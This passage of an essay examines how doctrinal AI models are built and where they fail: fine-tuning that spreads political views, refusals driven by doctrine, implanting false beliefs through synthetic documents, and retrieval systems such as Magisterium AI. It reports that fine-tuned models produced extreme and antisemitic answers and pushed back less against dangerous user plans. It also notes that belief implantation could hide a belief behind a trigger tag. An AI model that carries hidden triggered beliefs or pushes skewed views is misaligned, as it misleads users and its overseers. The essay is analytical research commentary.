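| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

All thirty shifts are statistically significant. Answers on everyday subjects such as holiday plans and food also shifted. As a control, the researchers asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and these answers barely changed.

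Fine-tuning even shifted the models' choices between literal left and right. When asked to choose between turning left or right, or stirring clockwise or anticlockwise, the original model chose right or clockwise 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics did so 54% to 55% of the time, and those trained on left-leaning economics 39% to 42%. Economic views cannot explain this, so the effect probably spread at least partly through associations between words.

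### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also used two sets of 85 prompts meant to draw out hard-right and hard-left views. A judge scored the extremity of the responses from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09 on the hard-right prompts and 0.11 on the hard-left ones. After fine-tuning on the right-leaning data, the scores were 0.28 and 0.31, and after fine-tuning on the left-leaning data, they were 0.17 and 0.37.

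A change in ideology only partly explains these scores. The model trained on right-leaning answers also became more extreme on hard-left prompts, and the balanced and right-leaning sets both raised the hard-right score to 0.28. Many of the prompts are worded to draw an extreme reply, so all three kinds of training may have made GPT-4.1 more likely to argue whatever position it was prompted to take.

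Open questions give clearer evidence. The researchers asked "What do you think about…?" with eight groups or topics, such as immigrants and gay marriage, and sampled twenty answers to each. The original and balanced models gave no extreme answers, while the left-leaning model gave them about 1% of the time. The right-leaning model gave them 28% of the time overall and 70% of the time when asked about Jewish people. A related model, trained on the same right-leaning content in a chattier style, endorsed the pseudoscientific claim that genes explain most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and White people. None of the 200 economics answers dealt with race and intelligence.

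### Prompting and the balanced set

The researchers tested whether showing the model a few examples in the system prompt could replace fine-tuning. They used five of the 200 pairs, added an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, and averaged the results over five different draws. On new economics questions, the right-leaning examples moved the model by −0.21 in the prompt and −0.26 through training. On the ten other subjects, the model prompted with them hardly moved on average, and it went slightly left on criminal justice. The left-leaning examples transferred much better, reaching about 0.15 in the prompt and 0.21 after training.

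Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting can predict the direction in which training will move a model, and takes little compute. Their results support this for the left-leaning set but not reliably for the right-leaning one. They also used five examples for prompting and 200 for training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training itself from the effect of having more examples.

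The balanced set gives the strongest evidence that careful wording may not be enough. Its answers took no side, yet training on them moved the model to the right in all ten categories. One explanation is that the original model leaned left and the balanced answers pulled it to the middle. That fits the results on new economics questions, where its average went from 0.54 to 0.50. The researchers take the shift to mean that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers.

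They repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, but the results were inconclusive. The right-leaning set changed Gemma's average by only −0.04 and the left-leaning set by +0.09. The balanced set moved it further right than the right-leaning set had, by −0.06, which brought the average from 0.58 to 0.52, again close to the middle. But when Gemma had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the balanced set cut its share of left-leaning choices from 39% to 32%, further from an even split.

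### Further controls, tone and neutral data

A language model scored the main results, so they may reflect that model's own leanings. The researchers therefore also used forced-choice questions, which they scored by matching the answer letter. GPT-4.1 picked the left-leaning option 23% of the time after right-leaning training and 84% after left-leaning training. On 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, the original model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' by 0.047. This gap shrank to 0.008 after right-leaning training and grew to 0.072 after left-leaning training. Scores on school mathematics changed by less than one percentage point after training on economics, so a routine capability test would not have revealed the political shift.

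Ordinary commercial material had similar effects. Fine-tuning on 62 answers about topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts produced roughly three-quarters of the shift from the economics sets. Fine-tuning on 50 workplace answers in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.15, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

The tone of the training answers matters as well as their content. Economics answers with the same substance but in the usual ChatGPT style had weaker effects, moving the criminal justice score by −0.11 instead of −0.32. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote 100 accurate answers on food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model trained on them became much more credulous about health, religion and parenting. It also pushed back less against users who described dangerous delusions or plans, and its score fell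 from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is full resistance. Its answers to the hobby questions also took on the wellness tone, so the judge may have been reacting partly to style. Even so, a builder who trains a model to speak like a preacher or a party newspaper should check its answers on medicine.

Mixing in neutral data reduced the spread but did not reliably remove it. With 200 neutral examples on programming, productivity and practical tasks added to each set, the right-leaning shift fell to −0.02 on average and remained significant only for the environment and science. The left-leaning shift fell by half, to 0.10, and remained significant in all ten categories. Graham and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so the neutral data mainly weakened the right-leaning set, which was working against that lean. They also report that the neutral data did not change how extreme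 the left-trained model was, but they measured this only on hard-right prompts, where that model had not been extreme before the data was added.

### Consistency and overreach

This kind of spread is part of what the builder of a doctrinal model wants, because no list of examples can cover every question a believer or party member might ask. If a model learns an outlook from 200 answers and applies it to the next thousand questions, its answers will be much more consistent than if it had memorised each example separately.

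But the examples do not contain all of that outlook, and the model fills in the rest from what its earlier training text associates with people who talk this way. On the internet, arguments for consumption taxes sometimes come from writers who also hold particular views on race, though neither implies the other. GPT-4.1 picked up a stranger combination of views after training on the opinions of an imaginary classical-music snob. It moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment, which suggests that it had inferred a type of person rather than a political programme.

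A doctrine that doesn't match a familiar type is therefore most at risk. The Catholic Church condemns both abortion and the death penalty, positions usually held by opposite sides in American politics. A model fine-tuned on many Catholic answers about abortion but none about punishment could adopt the outlook of an American conservative and defend executions. Its answers would be consistent with one another but would still fail the first test of fidelity. The imagined church faces a less obvious version of this problem. After training on 200 stern answers about fasting, its model might tell travellers that they must fast too, although the church leaves that question open.

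Testing only the subjects in the training examples won't catch such errors. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that even their much wider tests can detect shifts only on subjects that someone thought to include.

### From stated belief to refusal

A doctrine usually governs conduct as well as opinion, but a model might condemn an act when asked about it and still help a user do it. In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 1a3orn (2025) tested whether a model that has learned to state Catholic beliefs will also decline requests that go against them.

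1a3orn fine-tuned a Mistral base model with 12 billion weights on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs. Ordinary factual answers made up 45% of the set. Another 45% came from DeepSeek V3, a general model instructed to reply as a Catholic, and covered matters such as baptism, abortion and why God created the world. None of these answers was a refusal. The remaining 10% were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, such as the question being gibberish or needing live information.

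The trained model refused 80% of about 40 requests that a strict Catholic might find objectionable, including one for arguments in favour of abortion. It refused only 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to Catholicism. It called one of these, a request for help persuading a friend to give up online role-playing games, deceptive or manipulative. When trained without the non-moral refusals, the model refused only 17% of the objectionable requests and deflected or half-answered another 17%. The model seems to need examples of refusal before it will regularly refuse on moral grounds.

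General text contains many examples of Catholics refusing things, so the base model may already have learned to imitate such refusals. To reduce this advantage, 1a3orn invented a religion called Gramenism, which worships a divine blade of grass and forbids single-grain bread and single-species lawns. After training on 12,000 pairs, about 45% of them Gramenist, the model refused about 60% of requests that broke Gramenist rules. Some failures came from getting the doctrine wrong. For example, when asked for a single-grain bread recipe, the model supplied one and praised the bread for honouring "the divine unity of one grain".

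1a3orn calls the results preliminary. A language model judged the refusals, and the post gives no refusal rate for a model trained on the same mixture without the religious answers, so it is unclear how many of the refusals were due to the doctrine. The model trained on the doctrine rarely refused unrelated requests, so it doesn't simply refuse everything, but it may refuse anything controversial.

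A refusal also doesn't prove that a model is faithful to its doctrine. The model refused to list arguments for contraception for an essay, but its Catholic examples contained no rule against giving such a list. Thomas Aquinas, one of the Catholic Church's most authoritative theologians, opened each question in his *Summa Theologiae* with the arguments against his own position, and a Catholic tutor might well help a student list arguments for contraception before answering them.

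### How firmly trained-in beliefs hold

A user who disagrees with a doctrinal model will often argue with it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how well newly trained beliefs hold up under such argument. It measures belief by whether the model applies a claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

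They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a general model with 70 billion weights. The claims varied in how strongly they clashed with what the model had already learned:

- Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Others were plausible but false accounts of earlier events, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
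- A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- The last group contradicted basic knowledge, for example by making gravity weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square.

Synthetic document fine-tuning was more successful than a persuasive system prompt or AlphaEdit, which directly edits the weights linked to a particular fact. For each claim, the researchers described a world in which it was true, and a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They trained Llama on these documents, each starting with a special tag, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

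Slocum and colleagues tested whether models applied a claim beyond direct questions by setting tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for instance, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied the false claim in such tasks after document training or prompting, but mostly did not after AlphaEdit.

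The first two methods, prompting and training on documents, gave different results when the researchers challenged the claim. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. The researchers also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Many of the claims learned from documents resembled true ones on this test, while prompted claims did not.

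The claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the least robust, even after document training. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly marked it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A doctrinal model could likewise uphold a teaching when a believer asks about it but list its errors when a sceptic asks for a critique. An evaluator who asks only direct questions would miss the critique.

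These results suggest that some doctrines will be easier to instil than others. The imagined church's rule that its Charter prevails over its Commentary contradicts nothing in the base model's training data, so it should hold well. A teaching that the earth is a few thousand years old contradicts much of that data and would probably be easier to dislodge. The experiments covered only factual claims, so moral rules remain untested. They also tested the beliefs only against argument, and later training can weaken them too.

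A newer technique aims to make a model's beliefs as easy to change as a prompt and as firm as those learned from documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to accept whatever claims appear in a marked block of its system prompt, using 200 to 500 documents per claim. Each comparison model learned a single claim from 10,000 documents. The new method worked better than prompting the original model, but the model's beliefs gave way when a user pushed back over several turns. A church with two schools could use one such model for both by changing the block, though a persistent user might get it to abandon either position. A builder could also use this method to hide a belief that appears only when a certain tag is present.

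## Answering from a library of approved texts

With retrieval, a church can add a new decree the day it appears without retraining the model, and each answer can link to its sources. But a search program has to find the right passages, and a general model still has to read them and write the answer.

### Magisterium AI and its library

The best-known system of this kind is Magisterium AI, named after the Catholic Church's teaching authority. The private company Longbeard launched it in July 2023. Its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, recalled starting with about 600 documents, such as the Code of Canon Law and the Catechism, in a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *What is Catholic AI?*. The library had 3,600 documents in September 2023 and 26,323 in April 2025, according to Ang (2025), *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*. Forbes' *This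 Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* gives a more recent figure of over 32,000.

Longbeard had expected users to ask what the Church teaches, but many described their own lives and asked what the Church would tell them. Canon law and the Catechism rarely cover such cases directly, so the company added papal homilies and audience talks, in which popes apply general principles to everyday situations. Sanders said this made a huge difference.

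Longbeard has changed the general model behind the answers several times. It began with OpenAI's models, tried Google's PaLM, moved to Anthropic's Claude and then to Gemini. By the time of the interview it was using an open model that Sanders called "OSS", probably OpenAI's gpt-oss. Forbes names Gemini and GPT models, so Longbeard may have gone back to Gemini for some of the work. Sanders said he would switch again "in a heartbeat" if another model did better on the company's own tests. Such a switch changes the model that interprets the library, though the library itself can stay the same.

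Press descriptions often blur the distinction between a language model and the library it draws on. According to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025), the only sources "in this large language model" were 27,000 Church documents. China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025) more accurately describes the design as standard AI models with a database of Church documents and some safety features added.

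Philip Larrey, a priest and philosopher who chaired the product's advisory board, said in August 2023 that the system used only official documents and was "never going to give you a wrong or false answer" (Religion News Service, *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine*). Michael Baggot, a bioethicist who worked on the same project, was more cautious. He told the National Catholic Register (*Magisterium AI*) that a restricted database made false answers much less likely, but that any generative system can invent things and users should always check the original documents.

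### Splitting the documents

Retrieval software prepares the library before anyone asks a question. JabRef's *RAG Architecture Implementation*, a design note for a reference manager, describes the usual steps. The software converts each file to plain text, splits the text into passages because a model can process only a limited amount at once, and computes a list of numbers for each passage.

Converting a scanned page to text can introduce a doctrinal error by dropping a "not", and splitting a text into passages can introduce one even when every word is preserved. Suppose the imagined church's Commentary states that the fast ends at nightfall, and its next paragraph says that the Charter takes precedence wherever the two differ. If the split falls between those paragraphs, the software may later retrieve the rule without its qualification. Aquinas's *Summa* is especially hard to split because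 its articles open with arguments against his own views. A passage taken from one of those openings would appear under his name but support a position he rejects.

Authority can also vary within a document. Ang explains that when a pope or council defines a doctrine infallibly, the arguments and scriptural references around the definition are not infallible. A passage containing only those arguments may still carry the whole document's label. Builders can reduce such errors by splitting documents at natural boundaries and attaching a title, section and degree of authority to each passage, but someone who knows the doctrine has to assign the degree of authority.

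### Ranking passages against the question

A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It learns to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and compares it with the passages, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The software multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the products to get q · p, then divides by the lengths of both vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 usually means the texts have little in common.

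A toy example with two numbers per vector shows how the ranking can go wrong. The question "When does the Friday fast end?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A Commentary passage on the end of the Friday fast has (0.6, 0.8), and the Charter's older wording, "abstinence on the sixth day until sunset", has (0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1. The Commentary scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the Charter scores 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80. The Commentary ranks higher because its wording is closer to the question's, and the score does not depend on which text prevails.

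The model receives only the top few passages. If eighteen sermons also discuss the end of the Friday fast in modern words, a system that passes on the best five may leave out the Charter. The model then can't apply the rule of precedence, because the passages it receives don't show a conflict. Mistral AI, which promotes a more elaborate kind of search, says one-pass retrieval works when a top result contains the answer but works poorly when the model must compare several documents. Keyword search can also miss the Charter. The tool described in SJSU Library's *How It Works* uses a language model to turn each question into a query of search terms, and a query for "Friday" would not find "the sixth day".

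A builder can add a bonus to the scores of authoritative texts. A bonus of 0.2 would raise the Charter passage to 1.00 and put it first. Ang's proposals for Magisterium AI show that such bonuses are hard to set for a real church. He wants newer documents to outrank older ones, as the 1983 Code of Canon Law replaced the 1917 Code, but he also wants greater authorities to outrank lesser ones, which puts the thirteenth-century Aquinas above many later theologians. He also wants the system to recognise that a teaching can remain valid after its wording becomes outdated.

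In July 2023, a user asked Magisterium AI why women cannot be priests, and it cited a statement from the *Summa* that women are in a "state of subjection". The source was on the approved list and the quotation was genuine, but Ang calls the answer theologically inadequate. Longbeard later corrected it. When Ang asked the same question in May 2025, the system drew on the Catechism and a letter by John Paul II instead.

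### Newer documents and excluded ones

Soon after the launch, Sanders told the National Catholic Register that a newer document should take precedence over one it updates, and that the system "does it okay some of the time" but not as well as the company wanted. He expected the next version to do better.

In April 2024, eight months after Larrey had ruled out wrong answers, the system still gave an outdated one. Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024) reports that the system answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, although recent Vatican guidance let priests judge when such a blessing was appropriate.

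The Vatican had rejected blessings of same-sex unions in 2021, so a passage from an older document may have outranked the new guidance. Or the library may have lacked the guidance, or the model may have received it but followed its earlier training. A user sees the same "no" in all three cases. Sanders replied that the answers may not be perfect and that people should talk to a human being if an answer seems wrong, but a user would need to know about the new guidance to suspect a problem.

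A year later, Ang found that the system had the opposite problem. He asked about blessings and told it to disregard *Fiducia Supplicans*, the Vatican declaration that allowed them, but it cited the declaration anyway. When he asked for the meanings of the conjugal act according to *Familiaris Consortio*, an earlier papal document, it used only that document. Both results make sense if the software searches with the user's own words. Naming a document probably moves the question's vector closer to it, even when the user wants to exclude it. To exclude a document reliably, the search program would need a setting for it.

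### Writing the answer

The software puts the chosen passages and the question into one long input, and the model writes an answer with references. The model can misread a passage, combine two that should be kept separate, or fill a gap with something from its general training. Readers therefore have to open the referenced document to check whether it supports the sentence.

The fault was milder when Ang asked Magisterium AI why the Holy Spirit had to come after Christ's Ascension. Its answer cited authoritative Church documents but stayed vague for seven paragraphs. The website Catholic Answers explained the point in two paragraphs, using a passage from the Letter to the Hebrews. Ang found nothing false in Magisterium AI's answer, but it left out this key passage.

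### Three stress tests

In January 2025 Ang put three harder questions to Magisterium AI, and then to ChatGPT, Gemini and Truthly, another Catholic app. In each, two authorities appear to conflict:

- **Other religions.** Pope Francis said in 2024 that all religions are paths to God, while two earlier Church documents teach that the one true religion is Catholic and that salvation comes through Christ. Magisterium AI interpreted the pope's remark as respect for people's sincere search for God and upheld the Church's unique role.
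- **The death penalty.** The revised Catechism calls it inadmissible, but Aquinas thought it praiseworthy to kill a dangerous offender for the common good. Magisterium AI explained the difference as a development of doctrine and added that modern states have other ways to protect the public.
- **Ordination.** Canon law reserves it to bishops, but three papal bulls issued between 1400 and 1489 let certain abbots, who were only priests, ordain their monks. Magisterium AI upheld the general rule and treated the bulls as exceptions that popes had granted.

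Ang preferred Magisterium AI's answers to ChatGPT's on other religions and ordination. He found their answers on the death penalty comparable, though Magisterium AI's was better structured and more complete. ChatGPT's clearest mistake was to say that ordinations by such abbots are invalid, because the Church has never declared the ordinations performed under these bulls invalid. Gemini declined to answer the questions on other religions and the death penalty but did about as well as Magisterium AI on ordination.

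The answers are good, but they reveal little about retrieval. Ang's prompts supplied the conflicting teachings, so the search program did not have to find them. On ordination, Magisterium AI attributed the exceptions to the pastoral needs of monasteries but cited only the Code of Canon Law, so this explanation probably came from the general model. Ang also graded the answers himself. Longbeard had given him confidential material for the article, and he thanks Sanders and other panellists for comments on an earlier version.

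### A disputed position presented as settled

Zagano (2025), a scholar who has long argued for ordaining women as deacons, made a later complaint in *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, an opinion column for Religion News Service. She reports that she asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons and received the answer that the Church "definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons". However, a synod, a consultative assembly of the Church, had left the question open.

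According to Zagano, the answer cited two recent articles from a conservative academic journal and applied Pope Francis's statements about women priests to deacons. She suspects that the programmers and software favour certain documents. Ordinary ranking could produce the same result without such a preference, because articles about women deacons closely match a question on that subject, whatever their authority. An undated copy of Longbeard's homepage describes a separate Scholarly Mode for theological works, but it is unclear which mode she used.

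Zagano is a party to the dispute, and other theologians would contest parts of her account. But if the question is open, the answer fails the second test of fidelity, whichever side is right about ordination. The repetition also makes it less likely that the answer was a fluke. If the system described the question as open half the time, the chance of it describing the question as settled three times in a row would be one in eight.

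Sanders has replied to a different critic, Marc Barnes, who addressed New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI* to him directly. The Faith & AI Project's *Can Catholics Talk to AI Chatbots?* (2026) summarises Barnes's argument as being that conversing with a chatbot can subtly change how people relate to truth, authority and God. Sanders replied, as quoted in Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, that "The AI is not the Magisterium" and has no teaching authority, just as a law library is not a judge. The comparison fairly describes the document collection, but the AI also writes answers, which a law library does not, and its statements about what the Church definitively teaches read much like rulings.

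### General models on doctrinal questions

General models can often state a well-known doctrine without a library of approved texts. For *A teologia e os LLMs* (2026), Freitas, Novais and colleagues put twelve questions in Portuguese to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, with web search turned off. The questions covered abortion, same-sex marriage and the Church in China. Two researchers asked them, one using a profile identified as Catholic and the other a new account.

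The models mostly gave the Church's position correctly, but some answers depended on who was asking. DeepSeek refused to tell the researcher with the Catholic profile who appoints bishops in China, but answered the other researcher in detail. When ChatGPT had to answer yes or no to whether the Church should accept same-sex marriages, it said "no" with its memory of the user switched on and "yes" in incognito mode.

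Freitas and colleagues nonetheless conclude that no model departed from official teaching on moral questions. That is hard to reconcile with the "yes", although the question was about what the Church should do, not what it teaches. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the profile from random variation between answers. It did not include Magisterium AI, so it can't show whether a library of approved texts would have helped. It does suggest that when a Catholic system answers correctly on a well-known subject, the general model might have done so without the documents.

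Systems built for the same religion can also disagree with one another. *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?*, a study from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, put 25 questions to 13 general systems, five Islamic ones and a chatbot persona modelled on the Islamist thinker Sayyid Qutb. All of them rejected jihadism, which the study defines as a militant reading of jihad that justifies violence for political or religious ends.

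The systems differed on Islamism, the view that Islamic principles should govern society, law and the state. The Islamic system Usul called an Islamic state a religious obligation. Muslim Assistant and Islamic Scholar denied that Islam requires a specific political system, and the other two Islamic systems took no side. The general systems stayed neutral but cautious. The Qutb persona, hosted on Character.AI, affirmed Islamism, but Character.AI's general mode did not.

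Two of the five Islamic systems, Muslim Assistant and Islamic Scholar, are hosted on ChatGPT, according to web addresses in the study's notes, so they depend on a general model that the study also tested separately. The study examined attitudes and did not compare the answers with any one school's teaching, so it does not measure fidelity. It does show that users can predict little about a product's positions from the word "Islamic" in its description.

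### When the retrieved text and the model disagree

Either the retrieved text or the model's earlier training can prevail, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a model without the library favours "nightfall" over "sunset" by 9 to 1, and reading the Charter multiplies the odds of "sunset" by 50. The odds are then 50 to 9 in favour of "sunset", so the model gives that answer about 85% of the time. If the model had started at 999 to 1, the same passage would raise "sunset" to only about 5%. Real models don't apply a fixed factor, but the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which trained-in beliefs were firmer, point the same way.

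Earlier training can also stop a model from using the passages. Longbeard dropped PaLM because, Sanders said, it refused to answer certain questions about Church teaching. Freitas and colleagues describe a subtler case. In an art installation in Lucerne, an avatar of Jesus trained on the New Testament answered visitors from a confessional. The installation's makers were uneasy because some answers reflected evangelical or fundamentalist views that conflicted with the host church's theology. All these traditions share the New Testament, so the slant may well have come from the general model.

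Sanders thinks the documents usually keep Magisterium AI faithful to doctrine, because the system always supplies them to the model on the most sensitive issues. He also worries about a model that is right 99% of the time and "says something crazy" the other 1%. He uses those percentages as an illustration, not a measurement. Ang's and Zagano's questions can't provide an error rate either, because neither person could change the retrieved passages and see whether the answer changed.

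Longbeard could measure how often the model follows a supplied passage over its usual answer. A tester would ask a set of questions without any passages and record the answers, then ask again with passages that contradict those answers. If the model followed the passage on 150 of 200 questions, the rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Some of the passages should be deliberately false, since a model that follows every passage will also repeat a corrupted one. The result would hold only for the model tested, so Longbeard would need to repeat the test each time it changed models.

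Sanders hopes to avoid the conflict by replacing the general model. He told The Cognitive Revolution that fine-tuning had failed on unusual questions, so Longbeard began training its own model, Ephrem, from scratch. The second version has three billion weights, and he said it scored 50% better than its nearest comparable rival on the company's internal fidelity tests. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) gives 2027 as the launch date.

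Even Ephrem needs outside data to learn languages and reasoning. Longbeard then trains it to take its answers from the Catholic material and use the rest only for skills such as understanding Korean. Sanders called this training "a messy process". The approved and unapproved material would conflict within the model's weights, so a tester could not simply remove a passage and ask the question again.

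## Questions that the corpus does not settle

A doctrinal model has to answer questions that its approved texts don't cover, whether it was trained on those texts or is given them with each question. For example, Magisterium AI will advise a user on whether a Catholic should watch *Titanic*. Ang found the answer detailed and theologically informed, though presumably no Church document contains a ruling on the film. The model had to extend general teaching to a new case, and there is a well-known argument that no finite set of examples determines how to do that.

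### Why a finite record leaves new cases open

The argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

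x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus, so even a perfect memory of them gives her no reason to answer 125 instead of 5. She might reply that she learned a general rule, not a list of sums. But the rule consists of words she has used only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can reinterpret them in the same way. Her dispositions don't settle what she should answer either, because they only show what she will answer, and she has none for numbers too large for her to grasp.

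Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", and nobody seriously doubts that the answer is 125. The argument is that something other than the record must make that answer correct.

Doctrines produce less exotic cases. The imagined church's Charter requires members to fast every Friday until sunset. A member moves to the far north of Norway, where the sun stays up for weeks in summer. She could read the rule as requiring her to fast until the sun next sets, weeks later. She could read it as requiring her to fast until sunset or the end of Friday, whichever comes first. She could also conclude that she need not fast when there is no sunset. All three readings give the same result for every fast members have kept so far, so even a complete archive of past rulings would not show which is correct. The church could write a guide to interpreting the Charter, but unforeseen cases would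 arise under the guide too.

Trained models do fail in roughly this way. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from the literature often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse. Anyone can detect an addition error by checking the sum. A doctrinal model's answer about Norway would probably read as smoothly as its answer about an ordinary Friday, so an error would be harder to notice.

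### What a community adds

Kripke's reconstruction of Wittgenstein includes a reply, although Kripke endorses neither the argument nor the reply. According to the reply, people say that the woman means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and when her mistakes are not bizarre. The reply does not require a fact about her alone that makes 125 correct. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), discussing language models, says that on this view a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct the performance.

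A community's practice considerably narrows the possible readings of its doctrine. Members of the imagined church would reject a fast of several weeks without consulting any text. Philosophers disagree about whether this answers the sceptic, since a community's agreement up to any given date is one more finite record. Critics such as Paul Boghossian also argue that the reply is incoherent, because it involves denying that there are facts about which rule someone follows while relying on rules about when to say that someone means addition.

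A builder can leave that dispute to philosophers because, whoever is right, a community can decide the Norwegian case when somebody asks, and its texts cannot. Barman and colleagues draw the same contrast between a speaker, whom an ongoing practice holds to a rule, and a model under test, which faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

A language model learns a good deal about human practice from its general training text, and would probably reject the fast of several weeks too. But most of that text describes the practice of people outside the church, which is probably the source of the exemption for travellers that the church never granted.

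### Silence and conflict

A corpus can leave a question open because its texts don't address it or because they conflict. Ang gives examples of gaps in Catholic teaching, such as what "fire" symbolises in Matthew 3:11 and how to decide many individual cases in morals and canon law. More than 6% of the user feedback sent to Magisterium AI indicated that official documents alone were not enough. Longbeard includes works by theologians and saints, which the model can quote, but a theologian's opinion doesn't settle an open question. The model may also fill gaps with material from outside the corpus. When Ang asked about the 2024 film *Conclave*, Magisterium AI gave generic remarks taken largely from web searches.

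When the corpus does not settle a question, a faithful answer would mark where the teaching stops and the model's application of it begins. It would be an error to treat the corpus's silence as a ruling, as Zagano accused Magisterium AI of doing on women deacons.

A rule of precedence between texts helps only once somebody has decided that the texts conflict. If a reader takes the Charter's "sunset" and the Commentary's "nightfall" as loose words for the same time, the reader finds no conflict, and the Charter's precedence does not apply.

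Real rules of precedence also need judgement. Ang explains that the weight of ordinary Catholic teaching depends on the nature of the document, how often the Church repeats the doctrine, and the manner of expression. These can conflict, as when a formal document makes a point once and a pope's homilies repeat something slightly different for years. One user wanted Longbeard to exclude popes' remarks in interviews on aeroplanes. Ang objected that authority depends on what a pope teaches, not where he teaches it, so a pope could in principle define a doctrine during a flight. A system that gives each type of document a fixed score would get that case wrong.

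### When the authority changes its teaching

An authority can also change an answer that the texts had settled. In 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism to call the death penalty inadmissible. The previous version had allowed it in rare cases, so a model that still reported that exception after the revision would be wrong.

Catholics have an influential account of how a teaching can change and remain the same teaching. John Henry Newman wrote his *Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* in 1845, just before he left the Church of England for the Catholic Church. He proposed seven tests for telling a genuine development from a corruption, whose names appear in Newman Reader's *Chapter 5. Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*:

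1. Preservation of type: the teaching keeps its original character.
2. Continuity of principles: the principles behind it stay the same.
3. Power of assimilation: it can absorb ideas from outside without losing its identity.
4. Logical sequence: the later doctrine follows from the earlier one.
5. Anticipation of its future: early sources contain hints of the later doctrine.
6. Conservative action upon its past: the new doctrine protects earlier ones and does not overturn them.
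7. Chronic vigour: the teaching stays alive over a long period.

The tests support both sides when applied to the death penalty. A defender of the revision can argue that the Church has always wanted to protect life and the common good, and that modern prisons make executions unnecessary, so the new teaching follows from old principles. A critic can answer that the Church accepted executions for centuries and that forbidding them overturns its past, so the revision fails the sixth test.

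Newman later called his tests "notes", a term that *Development of Doctrine*, from the Catholic bishops of England and Wales (CBCEW), describes as more cautious. It adds that he wrote his book in six months and published it unfinished, and that some of the tests are more satisfactory than others.

Learned readers of the same history reached opposite conclusions. According to Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption*, the historian Edward Gibbon and Newman's brother Francis saw the whole Catholic system as a series of corruptions. The theologians Edward Pusey and Ignaz von Döllinger accepted almost all of it and thought serious corruption had begun only in the nineteenth century. Newman held that the Church's doctrines were faithful developments.

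The tests also work better on past doctrinal changes than on future ones. Nobody can observe a doctrine's lasting vigour in the year it appears, and early hints of a doctrine are easiest to recognise once the doctrine exists. A model trained in 1990 on every Catholic document, including Newman's essay, could have produced arguments for or against the 2018 revision but could not have reliably predicted it.

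Political authorities can reverse themselves much faster. In the late 1930s the Communist International, which directed communist parties abroad from Moscow, called for a broad alliance against fascism, so the British party backed war with Germany at the start of September 1939. But the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in August, and by early October the British party, on instructions from Moscow, was denouncing the war as imperialist on both sides. Its leader, Harry Pollitt, lost his post for resisting the change. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the party supported the war again and Pollitt returned to his post.

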